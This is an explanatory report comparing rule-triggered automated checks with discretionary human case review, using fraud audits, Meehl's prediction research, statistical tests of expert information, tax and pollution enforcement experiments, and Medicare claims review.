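# What discretionary human review catches that rule-triggered automation misses

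## Rule-triggered checks and case review: how each works

A rule-triggered check automatically approves, refuses, flags or halts something when recorded data meet a condition fixed in advance. In discretionary case review, a person examines one case and may seek further facts and depart from the rule. Large organisations usually use both, but insurers, welfare agencies, online platforms and stock exchanges have handed much of their reviewers' work to automated checks, which are fast, cheap and consistent. These checks let some bad cases through and stop some good ones. A human reviewer would have caught some of those errors, missed others and perhaps added a few. The number of errors in each group, and how anyone could know it, matter again now that automated graders and classifiers are replacing human reviewers in overseeing AI systems.

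### One rule, taken apart

A company's payment software might flag every invoice above $10,000. It compares one piece of recorded data, the amount, with a condition, "more than $10,000", which is the trigger. If the amount meets the condition, the software holds the payment until a manager releases it. It pays every other invoice the same night. It would pay a $9,000 invoice for a roof repair that was never done, because the data don't include the state of the roof.

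Real checks work the same way but combine more fields. US government staff may buy small items with a charge card, up to a limit that was $10,000 in 2022 and 2023, and regulations forbid them to split a larger purchase to stay within it. For its *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024), the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) searched a year of card data for transactions that shared a date, a cardholder and a card number and together exceeded the limit. It found 12,144 "potential" split purchases, made up of more than 47,000 transactions worth over $188 million. The team did not examine individual transactions to see which were real splits.

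Payment data alone could not have told them. The US Army's purchasing rules, under the heading *Split Purchases*, describe a buyer who receives a $6,000 request on Monday and places the order, then on Wednesday receives a $5,000 request from the same customer for the same vendor. That is not a split, because on Monday the buyer did not know of the second request. Had the buyer known of both, the same two payments would break the rule. The amounts, dates and names are identical in the innocent version and the guilty one, and to tell them apart someone has to read the requests or talk to the buyer. (The VA search, which looked only within a single day, would have passed over both.)

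### What a reviewer can add

A person reviewing a roofing invoice can read the contract and related emails, call whoever ordered the work, inspect the roof, and compare the price with those of forty other roofs. The reviewer can also decide that the rule is wrong. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the check or score recommends.

Site visits can reveal facts that no one thought to record. For VA OIG's *Follow-Up Financial Efficiency Inspection of the Southeast Louisiana Veterans Health Care System* (2024), inspectors drew a statistical sample of 74 card transactions from about 44,800 and also made a site visit in New Orleans. There they learned that drug companies' sales representatives were emailing pharmacy staff and having them create purchase orders for particular patients' drugs. The staff relied on the emails without checking the patients' records for prescriptions,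 and did not know that they had to check. VA OIG projected that at least 940 transactions, worth at least $909,000, lacked any documented request from VA personnel. The sample could reveal the missing paperwork, but the inspectors learned who was prompting the purchases only through the visit. They did not show that the patients had no need of the drugs, so the problem may be only a weakness in the controls.

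A miss is a bad case that the check lets through, and a false flag is a good case that it refuses, removes or halts. A reviewer-only catch is a miss or false flag that a reviewer found and that the check, given its inputs, did not. The inputs matter because if a slightly better rule would have exposed the case using data already in the system, the reviewer's finding shows that the rule was poor, but not that the job needed a person.

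### Five ways to fail

The $10,000 rule can go wrong in at least five ways, and what a reviewer needs in order to notice is different each time.

A roofer who is owed $19,800 sends two invoices for $9,900, each below the amount that triggers a check. Both are truthful, and the software pays both. This is gaming, which means acting to satisfy a check while defeating its purpose. VA OIG's *Spot and Report Purchase Card Fraud* (2025), a one-page alert to staff, lists repeated splitting and purchases routinely made at or just below the limit as warning signs. The company could add a rule that sums each vendor's invoices over a week, but the roofer could then wait eight days or bill through a cousin's firm. A reviewer who sees that both invoices are for the same roof can recognize the split no matter how far apart they are sent.

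*False inputs that look consistent.* The roofer bills $8,000 for gutters that nobody installed, and attaches an order number and a signed completion slip. The fields all match because one person made them match, so further cross-checks within the file achieve little. A manager who reads only the file will be fooled as well. Forgery like this is common in frauds that come to light. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveyed 2,402 investigated cases of people defrauding their employers. It found fabricated physical documents in 39% of cases and altered ones in 33%. The VA alert points staff to evidence outside the paperwork, such as goods that never enter the inventory or services that nobody uses.

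Rule-triggered checks can flag legitimate invoices because they lack context. For example, a pipe bursts on a Saturday night and an emergency plumber charges $14,000. The software holds the invoice and the plumber goes unpaid, though a reviewer could clear the false flag with one call to the building manager.

A check can stop a legitimate payment because its rule or data is faulty. Perhaps someone set the $10,000 limit fifteen years ago, and prices have since risen so much that it stops routine orders every day. Or the software reads an invoice for 15,000 Japanese yen, roughly the price of a restaurant dinner, as $15,000. In both cases the check runs exactly as written. A reviewer can release the one payment, but the fault will affect later invoices too, so it is more useful to tell someone who can fix it.

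Rule-triggered checks can miss schemes that nobody anticipated. Suppose a company has rules for payments to suppliers but none for refunds from them. An employee cancels orders and has the suppliers send the refunds to a private account, which triggers no check. Once an inquisitive bookkeeper notices, the company can write a rule to catch similar cases without relying on the bookkeeper.

A gap in checks does not mean that much gets through it. For *Government Purchase Cards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed small card purchases across the government and searched the data for suspicious categories. It found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases, but it did find incomplete documentation, which could let such purchases go undetected.

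### Information, discretion and being human

Comparisons of "human" and "automated" decisions usually change three things at once: how much information the decider has, whether the decider may depart from the rule, and whether the decider is a person.

Being human, having more information and having discretion are separate properties. A clerk who must hold every invoice above $10,000, whatever the explanation, is human but has no more information or freedom than the software. A fraud model that uses hundreds of fields has plenty of information but no discretion, because its formula determines the result. An LLM reviewer, a large language model that reads a whole case or record and gives a judgment on it, can have both information and discretion without being a person. It can be given the contract, emails and photographs, and its instructions can allow it to recommend payment against the rule.

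Suppose the company replaced its manager with a language model, and the model noticed that two $9,900 invoices described the same roof. That would show that human managers had succeeded at this task because they had access to the file. If the model failed with the same file, something other than access would have to explain the managers' success. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, observes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, and that the range of what counts as machine-readable grows daily. A claim that some fact is beyond automation should therefore say when it was true. The fact that a roof was never repaired will still be missing from the record until a person or a camera checks the roof.

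### Approval prompts, appeals and tips

Many organisations have a person in the process but no case review. Suppose the manager receives the held invoices as a list, each with a vendor name, an amount and an "approve" button. The manager can refuse any of them but has only the information the software had. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Prompts that ask users to approve an AI agent's next step raise the same concern.

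High volume also limits how closely officials can examine each case. VA policy limits an official who approves card purchases for prosthetics to 40 accounts. In its risk assessment, VA OIG found 14 such officials above the limit, who together had about 326,400 transactions in a year. That averages roughly 23,000 each, or more than 90 per working day, which leaves about five minutes per transaction for someone with no other duties. The inspectors did not time the approvals, but few are likely to have involved an examination of the case.

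An appeal leads to a second review, but only of cases that somebody contests. A plumber whose invoice is held up will complain, but a roofer who has collected $8,000 for gutters that don't exist won't. Appeals therefore reveal false flags but leave nearly all misses undetected.

Tips, by contrast, come from someone who already knows of or suspects a fraud. ACFE found that tips first exposed 43% of the frauds in its survey, against 15% for internal audit, 13% for management review and 3% for automated monitoring of transactions or data. About a third of the tips came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and vendors. These figures don't establish that human review catches far more fraud than software does. A customer who reports a bribe is not reviewing a case, and the survey covers frauds that happened and that an examiner then investigated, so it may leave out payments that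 software blocked at the outset. The frauds that automated monitoring did find had typically run for seven months, compared with twelve for those exposed by tips.

However, a tip can start a review, and together they can find more than either would alone. In St. Louis, VA OIG followed up an allegation that cardholders had split purchases for installing fire stops, barriers that slow the spread of flames and smoke. It confirmed 25 split purchases worth about $61,000. It then reviewed the same vendor's other work and found 153 more, worth about $364,000, that were unrelated to fire stops. It also found that 211 of the vendor's 268 purchases exceeded the $2,000 limit that then applied to construction. Those 211 are weak evidence for the value of human judgment, because an automated check could have caught them from the amounts if the records marked the purchases as construction.

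Cases reach a reviewer through flags, appeals and tips, none of which show how many bad cases went unquestioned. To find that out, an organisation needs a random audit, in which reviewers fully examine randomly chosen cases, including ones the check passed.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychological research challenges the case for letting people depart from rules. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts about people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with forecasts from a formula or a table of past rates. The formulas did as well or better almost every time. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed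 the two about equal and 8 favoured the expert. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a fuller account of the same research by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, but the extra information did not give them an advantage. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading personality and interest tests and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

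Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from how the forecasts are scored. Suppose a group of cases all have the same recorded data, x, and a share q of them turn out bad. A forecaster who has only x must give every case in the group the same probability, p, of turning out bad. Under a common scoring rule, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the group's average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If 3 in 100 invoices with the same recorded data are fraudulent, the best forecast from those data is 3% for each invoice. A reviewer can do better on average only by using a fact outside x to distinguish among those invoices.

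Meehl's famous example of such a fact is a broken leg. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Once the researcher learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast, nobody would still rely on that estimate.

Grove and Meehl did not think the broken-leg example justified letting experts override formulas freely. They argued that experts and formulas are equally accurate where they agree, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. They then qualified this argument. Many disagreements arise because the expert weighs the same facts inconsistently, and these errors could outweigh a smaller number of sound broken-leg overrides. They tentatively advised that, if research confirmed this, experts should override formulas rarely and only on clear-cut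 facts. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

This evidence supports the $10,000 rule less than it may seem to. The rule is mechanical, in that it turns data into a decision by fixed steps, but nobody derived it from a record of which invoices turned out to be bad. Recht makes the same distinction with a tax credit that depends on a hard income threshold. Grove and Meehl included some crude cut-offs in their count, but found that the best results came from formulas with properly weighted inputs. They also excluded comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hard cases, whereas an invoice reviewer can hold the payment and investigate. And a formula built on past rates works only while the future resembles the past, which becomes doubtful once roofers learn what amount triggers a check.

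Grove and Meehl's explanation of why the broken leg is so persuasive does apply here. Anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows that someone wearing one is unlikely to go out for the evening. A roof with no new tiles meets that standard, but a manager's feeling that the roofer seems evasive does not. The record of such feelings in the 136 studies gives little reason to stop a payment because of one, though it may be reason enough to inspect the roof.

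## Testing whether reviewers add information: a statistical test and three field experiments

The studies that followed Meehl compared how often experts and formulas were right. That comparison helps a company that must choose one or the other, but it does not show whether the expert has information the formula does not use. A reviewer with such information can be worth keeping even if the formula is more accurate overall.

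### A worse forecaster who knows more

Suppose a company receives 100 invoices with identical recorded data, and 10 of them are for work that nobody did. A formula that uses only those data must treat all 100 alike. It pays them all and is right 90 times. A suspicious reviewer calls some of the building managers and holds 30 invoices, including 9 of the 10 false ones. The reviewer is right 78 times, counting those 9 and the 69 honest invoices that go through.

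The formula makes 90 correct decisions and the reviewer makes 78. But 9 of the 30 invoices that the reviewer held are false, compared with 1 of the other 70, and no formula could have separated the two groups, because their recorded data are the same. Refusing all 30 would be a mistake, but the company could inspect those 30 roofs and catch nine of the ten false invoices with 30 visits instead of 100.

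Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) make the same point algebraically in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where X is in the records and U is not. A formula estimates the effect of X precisely. An expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is high or low, and is somewhat inconsistent, so the expert's forecast is sign(X) + sign(U) + noise. This forecast can be much less accurate than the formula's, even though it contains information about U that the formula cannot have. A second expert, who ignores U and forecasts sign(X) + noise, can also be less accurate than the formula, and adds no information to it. An employer could not tell from accuracy scores alone which expert to keep.

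### Pairing cases and swapping judgments

The test that Alur and colleagues propose starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may refute:

Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's judgment and X is the set of recorded inputs. The double bar means "is independent of" and the single bar means "given". The formula means that once you know the recorded inputs, the expert's judgment doesn't help you predict the outcome. If that is false, the expert must be using something outside X. This is true however sophisticated the competing formula is, because any formula gives the same answer for two cases with the same inputs.

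In a small example of the test, a company has eight pairs of invoices, and the two invoices in each pair match in every recorded field. A reviewer decided whether to hold or pay each invoice, and the company later learned which were false. In two pairs the reviewer treated both invoices alike, so swapping the two decisions would change nothing. In each of the other six, one invoice was false and the other honest, and the reviewer held only one. The reviewer held the false invoice in five pairs and the honest one in the sixth.

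In each of the five pairs, swapping the judgments would turn two correct decisions into two mistakes, while in the sixth it would turn two mistakes into two correct decisions. If the reviewer knew nothing beyond the records, the choice of which invoice to hold in each pair was effectively a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 equally likely results, of which one gets all six pairs right and six get five right. Random choices would therefore score higher than the reviewer 1 time in 64 and the same 6 times in 64. The test breaks ties at random, which amounts to counting half of them, so the result is 4 in 64, or about 6%. This is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

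With more data, a computer does the shuffling. It swaps the judgments in each pair with probability one half, adds up the loss (such as the number of wrong decisions or the squared error), and repeats this K times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose loss is at least as low as the original's, with ties again broken at random. It is roughly how often a reviewer with no outside information would do this well by luck.

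Real cases seldom match exactly, so the test pairs the closest ones it can find. The danger is that the reviewer was reacting to the small recorded difference between them. The paper proves that, with a significance threshold of α, the chance of wrongly crediting the expert is at most

α + (1 − (1 − ε)^L) + 1/(K + 1)

where L is the number of pairs and ε is how far the swap in the worst pair departs from a fair coin toss. Exact matches make ε zero. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term is already about 0.095, so a nominal error rate of 5% could really be almost 15%. Looser matching buys more pairs at the price of a weaker guarantee.

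A reviewer who fails the test may still add information. If few pairs differ in both judgment and outcome, luck can explain almost any score. When records have hundreds of fields, close matches become so scarce that this version of the test is hard to use.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency physician has to decide whether to admit such a patient or send them home, usually before the invasive examination that would find the source of the bleeding. Many hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for factors such as low haemoglobin, low blood pressure and heart failure. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home.

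The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among patients with a bad outcome | Sent home, among all others |
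|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A cut-off of 2 would have been right 11 percentage points more often than the physicians and would still have admitted 97% of the patients who turned out to need it, so judged by accuracy alone, the physicians look replaceable. But no hospital would want the most accurate rule in the table, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. This is a second reason to distrust accuracy on its own, since it counts an unnecessary admission and a missed haemorrhage as equal errors.

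The paired test gave a different result for the physicians. Among the 100 closest pairs, swapping the decisions would have increased errors in five and reduced them in one, the same split as in the invoice example, and the p-value was 0.061. With 1,000 pairs, all exact matches on the nine inputs to the score, the split was 42 to 2. By the coin-toss arithmetic, a split at least that favorable to the physicians would occur by chance about once in 18 billion tries. With all 1,808 possible pairs, including 265 that did not match exactly, the split was 66 to 4. When physicians admitted only one of two apparently identical patients and the outcomes differed, they had nearly always admitted the right one.

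This result does not depend on how a hospital weighs the two kinds of error, because in every pair that affects it, a swap either adds one wrongful discharge and one needless admission or removes one of each.

The test doesn't identify what information the physicians used beyond the score. One possibility is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores them, and a patient's record may not mention them, but a physician can ask. Physicians may also have used detail that the score discards. It sorts haemoglobin and other measurements into bands, so two patients who "match" may have different laboratory results, which a physician can read and a better formula could also use. Alur and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the inputs, so the banding is less likely to be the whole explanation. A formula with access to the full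 medical record might still close much of the gap.

The test also assumes that the physician's judgment does not change the outcome. If being in hospital made an urgent procedure more likely, admitted patients would have more "bad outcomes" than the discharged patients they were matched with, even if the physician had chosen between them at random. In these hospitals a digestive specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see when a discharged patient came back. Both facts reduce the problem without removing it.

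Also, only 44 of the 1,000 exactly matched pairs count, because the physicians admitted most patients and so rarely distinguished between two who looked alike. The evidence that they knew something extra is very strong, but it does not show that their knowledge changed many decisions.

### Cases that look the same to every model

Exact pairing breaks down for something like a chest X-ray, since no two are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that a whole class of models cannot tell apart. They call a group of cases S indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

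|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that, inside the group, no model's output has more than a weak relation to the outcome. The models may sort patients into groups very well, but they are of little use for predicting how outcomes differ within a group.

Their method divides cases into such groups, then fits a simple equation in each group to predict the outcome (Y) from the expert's judgment (Ŷ). The paper proves that, compared with any model in the class, this lowers the average squared error in a group by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus a small allowance of 2α.

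Suppose half the patients in a group have the disease, and no model can do better than give each patient a 50% chance of having it. The squared error is 0.25. A physician diagnoses half the group as ill, correctly diagnosing 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. The covariance between diagnosis and disease is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and the error falls to 0.21. If the physician's diagnoses were unrelated to the disease within the group, the fitted equation would give them a weight of zero.

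Grove and Meehl could only advise experts to override formulas rarely and on clear-cut facts. With this method, the expert no longer decides when to override. Instead, the formula uses the expert's opinion in the groups of cases where past results show that it helps. In a test on diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, physicians did not beat the models on average, but their judgment improved the prediction for nearly 30% of patients, and those patients could be identified in advance. Human judgment also added a good deal in cases where several models agreed. Models trained on similar data can miss the same things, so their agreement is a poor reason to dispense with a human reader.

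A group is indistinguishable only for a particular class of models. The physician may have learned something from examining the patient that is not in the X-ray, or may have noticed a pattern in the X-ray that those models are too simple to express. A larger model could learn the pattern and split the group, but it could not learn what only the examination revealed.

### Outcomes seen only for the chosen cases

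All of this requires knowing how each case turned out. A hospital finds out about most of the patients it sends home, because the sick ones tend to return, but a tax office learns almost nothing about a firm it does not audit.

Suppose inspectors audit 100 of 1,000 firms and find evasion at 60. A formula would also have picked 100 firms, but only 20 of the same ones. The other 80 were never audited, so we can't tell whether the formula would have found more than 60 evaders.

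The gap also distorts the formula's training. An inspector might audit a restaurant with spotless returns because a former waiter has described its second set of books. The data will record that a firm with spotless returns cheated, but not the tip that led to the audit. If most audited firms with clean returns were chosen because of such tips, a formula fitted to the audits will treat clean returns as a sign of fraud.

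Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, call this the selective labels problem. They developed a statistical method for getting around it without random audits, applied it to the tax returns of Italian sole proprietors, and concluded that better audit selection could raise substantially more revenue. Random audits address the problem more directly. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, could build audit-selection algorithms from years in which Pakistan assigned its income tax audits entirely at random, so the results included firms and people nobody had suspected.

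A third way is a field experiment, in which people choose some of the cases, another method chooses the rest, and officials then examine both sets.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) ran a field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator targeted itself.

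To work out why, the researchers built a model of a regulator who has some indication of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will do most good. They estimated the model with the experimental data, and it implies that half of the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while the plants likely to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution by three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

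The factor of three therefore depends on the model as well as on the experiment. It is also weak evidence about human judgment, because it compares the officials' choices with random selection, which almost any sensible method would beat. A rule that sent inspectors back to the plants with last year's worst readings might have done as well as the officials, or better. The Gujarat experiment shows that the regulator knew something about which plants were dirty, but it does not show whether that knowledge was already in its files.

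### Tax audits in Senegal

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) also notes that the Gujarat experiment compared discretion with random selection. Its own experiment, in Senegal, compared discretion with a formula. Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm they audited, following rules of thumb such as avoiding small firms and those audited recently. In the experiment, inspectors still chose half of the firms for full audits, in which a team spends up to several weeks at a firm's premises, and the other half were selected by risk score. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, equal shares were selected by inspectors and by risk score, and the rest were selected at random. The 2019 programme included 1,298 firms in and around Dakar.

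The score was based on two kinds of warning sign. One was a discrepancy between a firm's own returns and what others reported about it, for instance when data from customs, state payments and trading partners implied more sales than the firm had declared. The other was an anomaly, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. Discrepancies counted for more, because a thin margin may only mean a bad year. Points were added up over four years, and the firms with the highest totals in each tax centre went onto the audit list.

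The researchers set the weights by judgment because Senegal had too few digitized audit results to fit them properly and because they wanted a formula inspectors could understand. In an early trial, a machine-learning model predicted past evasion about as well as the simpler indicators.

Results differ widely between versions of the study. The 2022 paper, which called its findings preliminary and used partial data, found that the two methods uncovered evasion at similar rates. In a 2024 seminar abstract, Brockmeyer still reported that they uncovered similar amounts, and added that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, September 2025) reported that the algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89% less evasion. The abstract attached to the *Reproducibility package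 for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which the World Bank posted in early 2026, puts these differences at 17 points and 47%.

The 47% is therefore the later figure and the better one to use. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the paper for the World Bank in a review also called *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. They reran the code on the restricted tax data and reproduced every table and figure in the paper's main section. That makes a coding error less likely, but it can't show that the tax office's audit records were complete. The result has changed from "similar" to 89% to 47%, so some caution about its exact size is warranted.

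Some of the 47% shortfall in detected evasion comes from audits that inspectors never carried out. The published abstract does not report how much, but the 17-percentage-point gap in completion rates limits the possible share. If we assume that missing audits count as finding nothing and would have found as much on average as the rest, the effect depends on how many of their own choices inspectors audited. If they carried out all of their own, they carried out 83% of the algorithm's, which would cut detected evasion by 17%. If they carried out half of their own, they carried out 33% of the algorithm's, a cut of 34%. The missing audits could account for the full 47% only if inspectors carried out about 36% of their own choices. At any higher rate, the algorithm's completed audits must also have found less on average than the inspectors' own.

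Firm size probably explains part of what remains, because if two firms hide the same fraction of their sales, the larger one owes more. In the 2022 version, the firms selected by inspectors declared 53% more turnover on average than those selected by the algorithm. However, that version had incomplete data and found no statistically significant difference in the sums that the audits recovered, so we can't use the 53% to calculate how much of the later 47% is due to firm size.

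The score counted low declared turnover as a sign of risk, which steered it toward smaller firms, while the inspectors chose firms where larger sums were at stake. Because turnover is in the records, a formula designed to find the largest sums could have made similar choices. To that extent, the inspectors did better because the score had the wrong target. The 2026 abstract limits this objection, though, by reporting that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

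It is unclear why inspectors skipped the algorithm's cases. Their spreadsheets labelled every case they had not chosen "New methods", including those selected at random, so they could not tell a firm with a high risk score from a random pick. Firm size was not the main reason, because inspectors were less likely to start the algorithm's audits at almost every level of turnover, and Brockmeyer found that observable characteristics could not explain the difference. Inspectors may have recognised firms that were not worth a visit, which would be a point in favour of discretion. Or they may have disliked being told whom to audit, in which case the skipped audits would be little evidence of what they knew and would mainly show how hard it is to introduce a formula into an office that doesn't want one.

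The same doubt applies to the audits that did take place. The inspectors who chose half of the firms also audited all of them, and the study measured success by what they found. They might have looked harder at the firms they had chosen. The researchers asked for equal effort, but they had no way to enforce it and could not change inspectors' pay.

In the 2022 version, the algorithm was more likely than the inspectors to pick firms with detectable evasion when outside data such as customs records existed, and less likely when they did not. Outside data existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Lack of effort by inspectors on the algorithm's cases would not easily explain this pattern, because it should have hurt the algorithm's performance in both groups. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that the score worked where a firm's returns could be compared with outside data, and that elsewhere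 the inspectors knew things that were not in the files.

The experiment also tested whether inspectors merely lacked the data. For randomly chosen desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the firm's combined records or a list of the three main risks the score had identified. In the 2022 results, this did not significantly increase the amount the audits recovered.

### Property values in Dakar

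Discretion did worse in another Senegalese tax experiment. Like many African governments, Senegal's had reliable information on only a small part of its tax base. For its first digital property tax census in Dakar, it needed a value for each building. Knebelmann, who ran the experiment with Pouliquen and Sarr, wrote on a World Bank blog that officials may know things about taxpayers that a formula leaves out, but their incentives may differ from the government's, and some officials are better at the job than others.

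The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to valuation methods that gave officials more or less discretion. *Discretion vs. Algorithms* (2023), an early version of the study, reports that the valuations were judged against market values from licensed property assessors. This benchmark was independent of both the officials and the formula, whereas the tax audits had no such benchmark.

The latest version, *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), evaluates the algorithm's accuracy, fairness and acceptance by citizens. The blog post on an earlier version reported that adopting the algorithm made the tax fairer, because officials had undervalued the property of the richest. Such errors lose revenue and shift the tax burden onto people with less.

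The assessors' values are also estimates, and they were not checked against sale prices. If the formula was fitted to assessors' valuations, it would also reproduce their habits, so testing it against other assessors' valuations would overstate its accuracy.

The result also doesn't prove that the officials knew nothing useful. Officials can set values too low and still know which of two similar houses is worth more, just as the suspicious reviewer at the start of this section was less accurate than the formula but had information it lacked. The paired test could settle this. Researchers would take two houses with the same recorded features, one of which the official valued more highly, and check whether the assessor also valued that one more highly. If the official's ranking was right much more often than chance, the best system would be a formula that gave some weight to the official's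 opinion.

### Why discretion won in one office and lost in the other

The two Senegalese experiments took place in the same tax administration, and Sarr worked on both, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from something general about Senegal's officials or government.

The most important difference is probably whether correct values were available for setting the formula's weights. An assessor can value a sample of houses in a few weeks, and those values can then show how much an extra floor or a better street adds to the price. Nobody can do the same for tax evasion, because firms try to hide the true figure, an audit may take months and still miss it, and the only known results come from firms that inspectors already suspected. The audit team therefore had to guess at the weights, whereas Grove and Meehl's successful formulas had weights fitted to known outcomes.

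The second difference is what the records contain. Much of what makes a house valuable is visible from the street, and once a census worker has recorded it, the official has little to add. But a firm's tax returns contain only what the firm chose to declare. Outside data can expose a false return, but there was none for most firms in Senegal. For those firms, inspectors could still use gossip, experience of the trade and the occasional denunciation, none of which the formula had. As Senegal digitizes more customs, payment and transaction records, outside data should cover a larger share of firms, and the inspectors' advantage should shrink.

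Skill and incentives also differed. Tax inspectors usually specialise in a sector or district, and they must carry out the audits they choose, so a poor choice wastes weeks of their work. An official who undervalues a villa faces no comparable penalty and may never learn of the mistake. Inspectors get some feedback from every audit, though only on the firms they picked. These differences plausibly make inspectors better at their task, but neither experiment varied them separately.

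## Medical claims: was the service needed, and was it given?

A medical claim, like a tax return, contains only what the sender chose to report. In the United States, a doctor or hospital sends the insurer a set of codes, and software decides most claims from the codes alone. The insurer needs to know whether the patient needed the service and received it, but the claim can't establish either.

Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare pays providers for each service. Medicare Advantage pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member, and the insurers pay the providers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs both.

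### From codes to payment

A claim to traditional Medicare identifies the patient and provider, gives the date, and uses standard codes to describe the service and the reason for it. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how private contractors process these claims. Their software first checks that the fields are complete and the patient is enrolled, then looks for duplicates. Two claims for the same procedure on the same day look like double billing, unless one has the code RT and the other LT, for the right and left sides of the body.

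Medicare next runs claims through more than 4.5 million rule-triggered checks, which it calls "edits". One rejects a bill for trimming 13 toenails. Another rejects a heart rhythm strip billed alongside a full electrocardiogram, which already includes the strip. Others check whether Medicare covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the form. If the claim passes, the contractor must pay it within 30 days or owe interest. Contractors processed over 1.1 billion claims in fiscal 2023 and manually reviewed only a small number. In a manual review, the contractor can ask for medical records.

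Automated edits check whether the codes on a claim fit together. A Michigan oncologist on MedPAC's list of convicted providers gave chemotherapy to patients who did not have cancer. Honest claims also pair a cancer code with a chemotherapy code, so no edit of this kind would flag the combination. The scheme came to light in 2013, after a colleague examined one of his patients, who was in hospital with a broken leg, and found no sign of cancer in her records.

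The same list includes an Alaskan rheumatologist who bought 369 units of medication and billed for 4,829. Any one of those claims could have been for a real dose. The fraud becomes obvious only when someone compares the billing with the purchases, which are not on the claim form.

### Reading the records behind a random sample

Each year CMS measures how much gets past the edits. Its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme draws a random sample of traditional Medicare claims, about 37,500 in 2025, or roughly one in 30,000. The programme obtains the medical records from the providers, and reviewers decide whether Medicare paid properly. Because the sample is random, the results can represent traditional Medicare as a whole.

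CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the latest rate at 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66% a year earlier. The rate varies widely by type of service. MedPAC gives 3.2% for most hospital inpatient care and 24.2% for medical equipment. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* (Ciolek, 2026) reports 11.8% for skilled nursing facilities, down from 17.2% the year before. That drop more plausibly reflects better paperwork or luck in the sampling, because the number of patients who need nursing care is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

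Missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68% of the improper payments. For hospices, Home Care Alliance of Massachusetts' *CMS 2025 CERT Report Highlights Persistent Documentation Gaps* lists missing physician narratives, inadequate certifications, missing records of required face-to-face meetings, and records that did not support medical necessity. CMS counts a payment as improper whenever the reviewer cannot tell whether it was right, so a hospice can care for a dying patient well and still fail the review because a doctor left out the narrative.

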